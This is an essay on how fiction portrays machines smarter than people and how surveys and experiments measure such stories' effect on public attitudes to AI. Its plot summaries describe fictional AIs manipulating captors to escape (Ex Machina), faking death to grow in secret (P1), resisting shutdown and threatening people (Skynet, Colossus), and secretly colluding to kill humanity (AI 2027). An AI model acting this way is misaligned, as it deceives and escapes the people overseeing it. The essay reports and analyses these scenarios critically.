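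Good (1962) also anticipated the plot of another story in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that America and Russia might build the first two superior machines. He thought the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, which might lead to world government. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

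Four years later, the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which much the same thing happens and leads to a dictatorship. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Charles Forbin builds a computer to control America's nuclear weapons, so that human error can never start a war. The computer immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. When the two governments cut the link between them, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it, and then act as a single machine. Jones may never have read Good's essay, and the idea was not hard to come up with during the Cold War.

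Colossus is hard to place among the three plots because it rebels against the people who built it but also prevents war, as Forbin designed it to do. In its closing speech, which Hipple quotes, it promises to end famine and disease and threatens to kill anyone who disobeys. It expects Forbin to regard it in time "not only with respect and awe, but with love", but he says he never will.

Ascher quoted an editorial that had assured nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Fredric Brown had mocked that hope in 1954 in "Answer", a story barely a page long. Engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine answers, and when an engineer leaps for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Forbin could not pull the plug on his computer either, because he had made its defences impregnable himself.

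By 1970, Good was making the argument without the lightning in Brown's story. In a passage in Muehlhauser's timeline, he pointed out that a machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good's scenario is more worrying than Brown's because people would agree to every step.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) returned to open war. Skynet, an American defence network, becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war. When it starts losing to the survivors, it sends a robot killer back in time to stop their leader from being born. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the company that will create Skynet is copying a chip from that robot's remains. Skynet's design therefore comes from a machine that Skynet built, and nobody ever has to invent it. Descartes's objection that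 something cannot come from nothing would be valid here.

*Ex Machina* (2014), written and directed by Alex Garland, gives a more believable origin for a superior machine. Nathan, who runs a search engine company, builds the mind of a robot called Ava using people's searches and facial expressions he has secretly recorded through their phones. He tests whether she can get a visiting programmer, Caleb, to help her escape. She succeeds, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Ava wins because she understands the two men better than they understand her, and much of what she knows about people comes from data they produced.

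### Machines that lose interest

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote the fullest version of the machine that turns away from people. He published *Golem XIV* in part in 1973 and completed it in 1981. Golem is one of a series of increasingly powerful American military computers, and it has become too intelligent to care about war. It refuses to work for the Pentagon, even when threatened with dismantling, and ends up lecturing to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

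In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a supercomputer named Golem lectures to scientists. In its first lecture, it tells them that whatever evolution builds is less perfect than the genetic code that builds it. An alga can live on sunlight, for example, while an eagle has to hunt. Golem has surpassed its own makers, yet its view of living things resembles the belief that a creation cannot exceed its creator. It does not apply this view to minds, which it thinks can reach higher levels by rebuilding themselves. Eventually Golem stops talking, and the scientists never find out why.

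The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge often wrote about people left behind by greater minds. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred travellers come out of suspended animation to find that the rest of humanity vanished millions of years earlier. They argue about whether it died out or became something greater. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds called Powers live in the outer parts of the galaxy, and most of them soon stop dealing with lesser beings. A malevolent Power that human researchers accidentally wake in an ancient archive instead enslaves whole civilisations.

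Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) tells this kind of story as a romance. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system, who learns from every experience. Near the end, she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. The operating systems also redesign themselves to run without matter, and they eventually leave together. Samantha is as fond of Theodore as ever, but talking with him has become very slow for her.

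A plot in which the superior machine leaves suits a writer who cannot show what such a mind thinks about, because the machine is gone before it has to explain itself. The plot also doesn't assume that people still matter to their creations, as stories do when machines rebel out of hatred for people or care for them.

### What novelists and researchers took from each other

Turing also referred to fiction when he discussed machines surpassing people. He told a British audience in 1951 that machines would probably outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In a passage from his 1965 paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction pointed out that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need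 to make. He added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Muehlhauser's timeline supports Good on this point, since novelists often described ideas before researchers seriously debated them. The hero of Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is a program that spreads between computers, makes itself more intelligent, and then fakes its own death to grow stronger in secret. Several decades later, researchers began to test AI systems for this kind of deception.

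Ideas also went from researchers to novelists. According to Hipple, Vinge traced his idea of the "Singularity", the point at which machines overtake people and the future becomes unpredictable, to a panel at an AI conference, apparently in 1982. In January 1983 he published an article in *Omni* that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Minsky wrote an afterword for Vinge's story "True Names", and three decades later the AI researcher Murray Shanahan advised Garland on *Ex Machina*.

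Vinge (1993) presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Nine of the thirty entries in his source list are fiction, including two of his own works. He cited "True Names", for instance, when he suggested that a machine with weak hardware might match a human mind but think very slowly.

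Vinge treated ideas from novels as if they were policy proposals. He argued that a law banning thinking machines, like the one in *Dune*, would only ensure that somebody else built them first. He called Asimov's dream of the willing slave "a wonderful one", but thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. Both arguments are about human rivalry and would be just as strong without the novels. Vinge based his forecast that machines would surpass people largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and used fiction for examples rather than evidence.

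### Forecasts told as stories

Recent films about AI have mostly kept to the older plots. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity tries to seize the world's nuclear weapons, and the heroes trap it in a storage device that a pickpocket pulls out at the right moment. *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) turns a rebel into a protector when its heroine rebuilds the murderous robot doll from the first film to fight a military android built from the doll's stolen design.

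In *Mercy* (2026), an AI judge gives a detective ninety minutes to prove that he did not murder his wife. A court gave the judge this power, much as the American government gave Colossus its missiles. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) is closer to *The Terminator*. A man from the future walks into a Los Angeles diner and recruits the customers to stop an AI from ruining the world.

Fiction now also appears in forecasts about AI. In part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an invented AI that escapes its developers' control, though they do not expect events to unfold exactly that way. A story can show how one step could lead to another, but it can also make a chain of uncertain steps seem more likely than it is.

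*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a forecast told almost entirely as a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. In the spring of 2027, a system called Agent-3 codes better than the best human programmers. By September, its successor, Agent-4, makes about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. *AI 2027* repeats Campbell's chain from F-1 to F-2 but adds dates, estimates of computing power and supporting research. Agent-4 also has goals that its developers did not intend, and it plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to them.

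The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down, replaces Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning people can check, and keeps control, although power ends up with a small committee. In the other, the race with China continues. The American and Chinese systems secretly strike a deal and design a single successor, as Good's two machines might have done in 1978. The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. It also keeps some human-like creatures that it has bred to approve of everything it does, which AI 2027 compares to corgis bred from wolves. Butler had also expected people to become like dogs to the machines, but he thought the machines would treat them kindly.

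## Why does fiction rarely show a mind greater than ours?

A writer can easily state that a machine is more intelligent than any human, but the writer has to come up with any plan or winning argument the machine presents. *AI 2027* says that Agent-4 makes rapid progress in algorithms, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues could not have written out those algorithms without first discovering them.

### Campbell's letter to Vinge

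Vernor Vinge ran into this problem at the start of his career. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, during his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. His younger sister thought the plot sounded dull except for a part about a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first, as "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the one he considered important. John W. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story for his magazine *Analog*.

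The chimpanzee, Norman, can recall the American government's secret files but keeps bringing up the wrong ones. He remembers the instructions for flying a light aircraft but stalls it just after take-off. A teenager could write Norman convincingly because Norman has an enormous memory but poor judgement, and his mistakes are easy to imagine.

Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, but he once tried something similar and sent it to Campbell. By Vinge's account, which *Vinge's Law* reproduces from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, the rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that a writer could wait until the superhuman was senile, as one television comedy did.

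Vernor Vinge came to see the difficulty of portraying a greater mind as more than a problem of craft. He had extrapolated from a simple piece of technology until he could no longer imagine what would happen. He wrote that Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could. This was an early form of the idea he later called the Singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the lesson as "Vinge's Law", the rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. A novelist can still make it believable that a greater mind gets its way, but can't show the thinking behind its success. Similarly, someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that Deep Blue will beat them without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict each move could play as well as Deep Blue.

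Authors can make a character seem somewhat smarter than they are themselves. Yudkowsky points out that they can plant the solution to a problem in an earlier chapter, give a character only puzzles that the character can solve, and decide that a clever-sounding plan works. They can also borrow other people's ideas, as Kubrick did when he gave HAL the winning moves from a chess game that two people had played in Hamburg in 1910. The novelist Larry Niven noticed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, which makes a fast mind much easier to write than a better one.

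In *Technological Singularity*, an annotated version of his symposium paper, Vinge (1993) called a mind that merely thinks faster than people "weak superhumanity". He thought that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He complained that much speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. An author can also imitate the weak kind by taking a long time to work out what a character thinks of quickly.

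### What plots require

Even an author who could imagine a greater mind would have trouble using it in an ordinary thriller, because a thriller needs an opponent who might lose. A reader commenting on Wei Dai's *fictional evidence vs fictional insight* pointed out that if the robot assassin in *Terminator 2* were competent, the film would end the moment it had a clear view of its target, the boy John Connor. Skynet, the AI that sent the robot, could also have killed him as a baby or sent a 100-megaton bomb instead. The heroes have a chance because Skynet does none of this. Their opponent is far stronger than they are but a much worse strategist than the commenter.

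The audience also has to understand what the machine wants. Skynet wants to survive, and Colossus wants to rule and eventually to be loved. Viewers recognise these motives because people have them too. A machine that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, a standard example in discussions of AI risk, would need much more explaining. Familiar motives make the machine resemble a human character, such as a dictator, with unusual powers.

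The science fiction writer Ted Chiang said in Vanity Fair's *We Have Built a Giant Treadmill That We Can't Get Off* (2023) that personifying things makes it easy to tell a dramatic story, whereas what people call AI is more like a system. Writers do tell stories about systems and bureaucracies crushing people, but he thought these were harder to write and less visceral.

Film-makers usually give the machine a voice or a body. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* speaks to the crew through the ship, and Ava in *Ex Machina* has a body with a human face. A voice limits the machine to the speed of conversation, and a body keeps it in one place, where people can lock it in or shoot it. Samantha in *Her* partly escapes these limits by holding thousands of conversations at once, but the audience can follow only the one with Theodore.

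Finally, the heroes need a weakness they can exploit, and writers tend to choose one that lets them win through a human quality. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Changeling" (1967), Captain Kirk gets a murderous space probe to destroy itself by pointing out that it has made a mistake. The probe is far more powerful than the crew, but it doesn't notice a trick that most viewers recognize. A wiser machine would have expected the trick, so the writers would have had to invent one that such a machine could not foresee.

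Some fictional machines do defeat humans. In *Ex Machina*, Ava outwits the men studying her, which comes closer to wisdom than anything Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. But a clever human prisoner might have done the same, which is partly why audiences can follow her plan.

### Ways around the problem

Most writers follow Vinge's advice and keep the greater mind out of sight. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and had a "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. He described two of these tricks in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke. One is a disaster that returns civilisation to a lower level of technology. The other is the Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the laws of nature limit how intelligent anything can be in each part of the galaxy. Both let a writer keep "human-size characters".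 The reader accepts that greater minds are possible but learns almost nothing about them.

Another method is to show only what the greater mind leaves behind. In Chiang's very short story "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), people share the world with superintelligent "metahumans". He told Vanity Fair that he wrote it in response to talk of the Singularity, and that he had wondered what it would be like to watch incomprehensible events from the sidelines. The story also rejects the belief that a creation cannot exceed its creator, since the technologies behind the metahumans were "originally invented by humans, and they were no smarter than we."

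A story in the magazine Lightspeed takes a similar approach to a being called the Twenty-One Second God. Within an hour, rumours of it go from conspiracy theory to working hypothesis, and reputable sources admit that something may have come together in those seconds, though they aren't sure what. This is like knowing that Deep Blue won without seeing the game. The approach is realistic about what people could understand, but readers have to take the author's word that a great mind was responsible.

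Stanisław Lem did the opposite in *Golem XIV*, which consists largely of lectures by the machine, so Golem needs no enemy, no weakness and hardly any plot. The ideas are all Lem's, but he had years to work them out, and a reader can suppose that Golem is simplifying for its human audience. Of all these methods, the lecture has the best chance of making a machine seem wiser than people and not just more powerful. But it works only to the extent that Lem's own ideas are good, and many readers will find a lecture less exciting than a war.

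Chiang attempted the hardest way of portraying a superhuman mind in "Understand" (1991), by having it narrate in the first person. The narrator, Greco, nearly drowns, and doctors treat his damaged brain with hormone K. The drug also makes him far more intelligent, and he eventually injects himself with a fourth dose. He starts to design a new language because he finds existing ones too weak for his thoughts, complaining that they are "hardly fit for speech, let alone thought" (quoted in Crockett, *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, 2025).

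Chiang still has to tell the story in English. According to *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, Greco never says anything that Chiang could not have said. Greco makes discoveries in number theory but never states them, and he describes his extraordinary poem without quoting a line. Chiang gives enough hints to keep these claims from sounding like empty boasting, but if he gave many more, readers would start to notice an ordinary human mind behind them.

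Greco finally meets Reynolds, another man who has taken the drug. Reynolds speaks five words that sum up a revolution in sociology, and Greco replies with seven that improve on it. Readers never learn any of the twelve words. Reynolds then wins by telling Greco to "understand". From clues Reynolds planted earlier, Greco works out the thought that destroys his mind.

Chiang's story is impressive, but it still ends in a duel that the more cunning fighter wins. Greco wants beautiful knowledge and cares little about other people, so it isn't clear that he is wise. Susan Blake asked Chiang in a letter whether a nearly omniscient character has wisdom or only knowledge.

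### Can a story count as evidence?

If a story's machine is only as clever as its author and has to lose for the sake of the plot, its defeat is poor evidence about real machines. Yudkowsky (2007) made a broader complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He reported that, more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots, and he argued that this is a mistake even when nobody believes the story.

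Yudkowsky's first reason is that stories contain no probabilities. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability, and a black discus with 45% probability.

His second reason is that a story picks out one detailed possibility from an enormous number. His example was *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds that a claim is true. Suppose a very specific scenario starts with odds of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are still only 1 to 4, but a handful more bits would make it nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to identify a scenario worth discussing, and anyone who starts by asking whether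 *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step. The reasoning is sound, though the numbers are only illustrative.

Films also lead people to discuss who would win a war with machines instead of what kinds of mind people could build. Yudkowsky noted that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. People don't treat the films as prophecy, but they cite them as if the war had really happened on another planet.

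Someone once argued that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. Vinge may have limited Blumenthal simply because he could not have written a character with the intelligence Blumenthal would otherwise have had.

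In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes a related distortion he calls *good-story bias*. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That may be much more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots, he writes, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommends giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to exciting ones.

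Bostrom offered this as a supposition and did not test it. It also does not favour either side in the argument about superior machines, because the boring possibilities include both a machine that wins without a fight and one that never becomes much more capable than people.

Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would already have considered every possibility and would learn nothing from a novel. People have not considered every possibility, so a story can draw their attention to one they should have been taking seriously. *Learning from counterfactuals* adds that readers can learn from how they react to disasters that never happened. Another commenter on Wei Dai's essay thought it would be better to ask directly what could happen than to rely on what makes an entertaining story. That seems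 right when someone is doing the analysis, but stories often describe a possibility before anyone analyzes it, as Campbell's did with recursive self-improvement.

Chiang uses fiction much as Wei Dai recommends. He told Crockett that he looks for a philosophical question that a story could dramatise, and that philosophers' thought experiments often resemble science fiction. But he firmly distinguishes exploring an idea from predicting it. In TIME's 2023 *Ted Chiang*, he called a computer that makes itself superintelligent "a really interesting story idea" and found it "jarring" to hear people talk as if it would really happen. He is right that a good story does not make an event likely, but the case against an intelligence explosion also has to rest on something other than its appeal as fiction.

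### What audiences might conclude

People who have watched many brilliant machines lose to love, courage or a simple trick could conclude that machines may become stronger and faster than people but never wiser. That conclusion would support the breadth claim while still accepting that calculators and chess programs outperform people. This is an inference from how stories work rather than a finding about audiences, and the same films could just as easily teach people to expect machines that overpower them.

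Writers would struggle to portray a mind greater than ours whether or not engineers could build one, so the shortage of convincing examples in fiction is almost no evidence that engineers can't.

Vinge's Law limits fictional characters because they do not think, so a writer has to work out everything they say. Chiang had to find every word that Greco speaks. Deep Blue calculated its own chess moves, so its programmers did not have to find them. The law can still sound like proof that nothing exceeds its maker, because a character is a made thing that cannot seem much smarter than its author.

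## How much do these stories change what people expect of AI?

Films could lead people to fear machines, or to support a ban on some kinds of AI, without persuading them that a machine could be more intelligent than its makers. Fear, support for policy and this belief are therefore separate outcomes, and a study of one may reveal little about the others. Most researchers have measured fear or support for policy.

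### Where people say they learn about AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Asked in July 2019 where they learned about AI, 45% named social media, 42% named television reports and commentaries, and 40% named films or television shows. Only 13% mentioned using products that contain AI. Chatbots have since given far more people direct experience of AI, so fiction probably has more competition now. The researchers used online panels, which they warn do not represent the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

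Kelley and colleagues also cite two earlier polls. In a CBS News poll from 2016, only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a Blumberg poll, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure combines Hollywood films and shows with news reports and friends' posts.

Most people have evidently met AI in fiction, and many count fiction as a source of information, but this doesn't show what they took from it. Far fewer people mention fiction when researchers ask open questions. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. *Scary Robots*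 (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction, too few for the researchers to draw any conclusion about its influence.

People can pick up an idea from a film without naming it. A quarter of the British answers described AI as robots. Cave and colleagues think this is partly because films often give AI a body, and partly because AI and robotics overlap as fields.

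### Which futures worry people

Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 people how they felt about eight *AI narratives*, the recurring stories, fictional and non-fictional, through which people understand intelligent machines. They weighted the answers to match the UK population. The narratives form four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear. For example, the hope of an easier life is paired with the fear that people will become unnecessary.

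Respondents rated each future from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. They used the same method to measure how likely people thought each future was.

| Narrative | What it describes | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | AI makes daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
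| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Immortality | AI improves medicine so much that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
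| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only the prospects of an easier life and an endless one excited respondents more than they worried them. The researchers had classed smarter weapons and the perfect friend as hopes, but respondents found both more worrying than exciting. People worried most about relying on machines too much or preferring their company, which is closer to Butler's warning about dependence than to *The Terminator*. They worried slightly less about machines becoming more powerful than people.

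The two most worrying futures, obsolescence and alienation, are hard to tell apart because the researchers accidentally mentioned relationships and socialising in both descriptions. They also asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", so a newspaper article counted as much as a film. The survey shows how people feel about ideas that fiction has often used, but it can't show that fiction gave them those feelings.

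Fear also varies widely between countries. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, between 30% and 33% of people in Australia, Canada, France and the United States expressed some kind of worry. The figure was 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. Some respondents clearly had films in mind. One American said "It ALWAYS ends badly" and asked whether nobody watched or read science fiction.

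Kelley and colleagues point out that the high figures in English-speaking countries fit the claim that the media there dwell on AI's dangers. They did not test that explanation, and there are others. For instance, members of survey panels in India are unusually likely to give answers they think will please.

### What happened when researchers showed people a film

A better way to test whether stories change attitudes is to show people a story and compare them with people who saw a different one. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this in *Meaning Through Fiction* with 56 young adults from introductory social science classes, 41 of them women. They randomly assigned 29 people to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), which is unrelated to robots and follows three journalists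 and the inventor of a time machine. Everyone answered questions about robots that help old people after the film and again online about two weeks later.

People who had watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. They scored a point higher on a five-point scale straight after the film, and the gap was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot at either time.

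Appel and colleagues did find an indirect link. People with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that using one would suit them, and those who felt that way were more willing to use one. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea may also put some people off, which would hide any overall gain. That is possible, but the experiment controlled only which film people watched, so people who already liked gadgets might have had clearer ideas and been keener on robots anyway.

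The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect on willingness. It also can't show how a film about a frightening robot would affect people, because the robot in this film was kind. Still, the film's picture of a machine stayed with people for at least two weeks, apparently without making them want one.

Fiction can also make robots less unsettling. In an earlier experiment by two members of the same team, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did.

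### Killer robots and the case for a ban

Some of the best evidence on policy comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and critics accused them of using science fiction to scare the public.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested that accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. In one question, half the respondents read about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% strongly opposed them.

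Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested the "killer robots" label again.

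Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Opposition was even stronger when the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted viewers.

The reminder's effect is fairly good evidence that science fiction influences these fans, because they did not choose whether to be reminded. The link between viewing and opposition is weaker evidence, since people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in other ways that affect their views on weapons. A list of film titles is a much milder treatment than a film, so the experiment can't rule out that watching *The Terminator* would change more people's views.

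When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Their reasons were mostly philosophical, moral or tactical. Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves probably worry people more than the campaign's language does.

Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the "killer robots" label mainly to interest the media, which seems to have worked. Commentators had assumed that they wanted to frighten people with images from films. Even if the label came from science fiction, the campaign's aims and arguments may not have. Researchers often asserted that popular culture shapes global policy but rarely observed it happening, so Carpenter later interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

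Public opinion on these weapons is not necessarily fixed. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva. He agreed with much of what she wrote, but his research found that support for autonomous weapons rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary. Practical arguments for the weapons seem to affect opinion more than a frightening name does.

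Brewer and colleagues studied support for AI more generally, asking people whether they supported its development, public funding for research, and a complete ban. They interviewed people in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later. This design can show whether people's viewing habits predict how their opinions change, though something else could still be causing both.

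Overall, people who watched more science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI at the start than other people, and their views did not change in a different direction afterwards. They were also no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe it as a danger, but also more likely to describe it as a benefit, and their support tended to grow.

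Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Brewer and colleagues measured support on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who regularly followed technology news, their model predicted later support of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who hardly watched any. Among science fiction fans, it predicted 2.65 for those who rarely talked about technology and 1.77 for those who talked about it regularly.

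Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI, which was mostly positive, led fans to see menacing films as exaggerated, and that frightening films gave people more to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The gaps look large because they compare people at the extremes. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's later views.

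In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people were most supportive of AI when they read about its benefits and saw pictures of friendly robots, and least supportive when they read about its dangers and saw pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet. This suggests that an image from a film can strengthen a message people are already getting elsewhere.

### Do stories affect the belief that machines can exceed people?

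None of these experiments measured whether people think a machine could be more intelligent than its makers. Some of the nearest evidence is in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), which reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. About 46% said they got information about AI from entertainment, almost as many as got it from the news. Asked what AI can do, 19% selected "take over the world" from a list. People who got information from entertainment were not significantly more likely to select it than those who didn't.

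Nader and colleagues found that 24% of people who considered AI in entertainment realistic thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who considered it unrealistic. The researchers report this link as statistically significant, but a gap of five percentage points between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be due to chance. Even a real link would not show which belief came first, because people who already expect machines to take over are likely to find films about it realistic.

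Respondents who thought fiction about AI was realistic were more likely to be optimistic about the future of AI, so thinking this does not seem to make people gloomy. They may have had different stories in mind from the ones critics worry about. Majorities found the AI in *Black Mirror* and *Her* realistic, while only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films and 29% of *The Matrix*.

People also change what they take from a story. Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed film clips to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a disaster like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic, but expected it to look nothing like the film. That person imagined an AI, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, destroying the world by accident while trying to improve some product.

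Taking over the world is a poor measure of intelligence, since Čapek's Robots did it without thinking better than people. The British survey has a similar problem. In it, 30% of respondents thought it likely that AI would enable computers to become "more powerful than us", and 16% thought it unlikely. Someone could think this likely because computers will control weapons and power stations, yet still believe that no machine will ever think better than a person.

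In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish the futures people can imagine from the futures they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after chatbots had become common. None was taking a science or technology degree, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they thought would happen.

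The students easily imagined bad futures, many of them straight from films. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" They described good futures more briefly and vaguely, mentioning better healthcare or more security but giving little detail about how people would live. They did not usually treat films as predictions, and were more likely to think that milder versions of the same problems could happen.

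Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the vivid bad futures and the vague good ones an *imagination gap*, and blame it on a shortage of positive stories for people to draw on. Interviews with 60 students in one city can't establish how common the gap is or whether films caused it. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than a world where things go well, which would also help explain why so many films are about disasters.

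The interviews show that someone can picture a machine uprising in detail without expecting one. Similarly, people could enjoy a film about a machine that outthinks its makers and still be convinced that nobody could build it. A direct test would be to randomly assign some people to watch a film such as *Ex Machina*, then ask them weeks later whether engineers could make a machine better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The film might make the idea seem more plausible, or make it seem like something that happens only in films.

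### Has fiction distorted the debate?

Some researchers worry more about how films affect public debate than about how they affect each viewer. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is the main statement of this worry. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Cave and Dihal worked. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, including scientists, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers.

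Most people know little about how AI works, so they rely partly on stories to understand it. The best-known stories are about machines that look human and bring either paradise or disaster. If people come to fear these machines, they may pay less attention to problems that already exist, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping plot. Politicians may then regulate the wrong things, because they share the public's fears or respond to them. Research money may also go to the topics that popular stories make prominent.

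Exaggerated hopes can do harm too. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who led America's atomic energy agency, said that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting the promise decades later. According to the report, several workshop participants thought that public fear of nuclear power had done some good by encouraging the industry to take safety seriously.

Each step in this argument is plausible, but the report assumes fiction's influence more than it demonstrates it. It states that the *Terminator* films have "been shaping the public perception of AI since 1984", but Young and Carpenter found that being reminded of such films had no significant effect on most people. Its case studies of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change are mainly about non-fiction, such as scientists' promises and campaigners' warnings. The Royal Society acknowledges that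 the report is not a systematic review and calls for more research on how stories affect the regulation and reception of AI.

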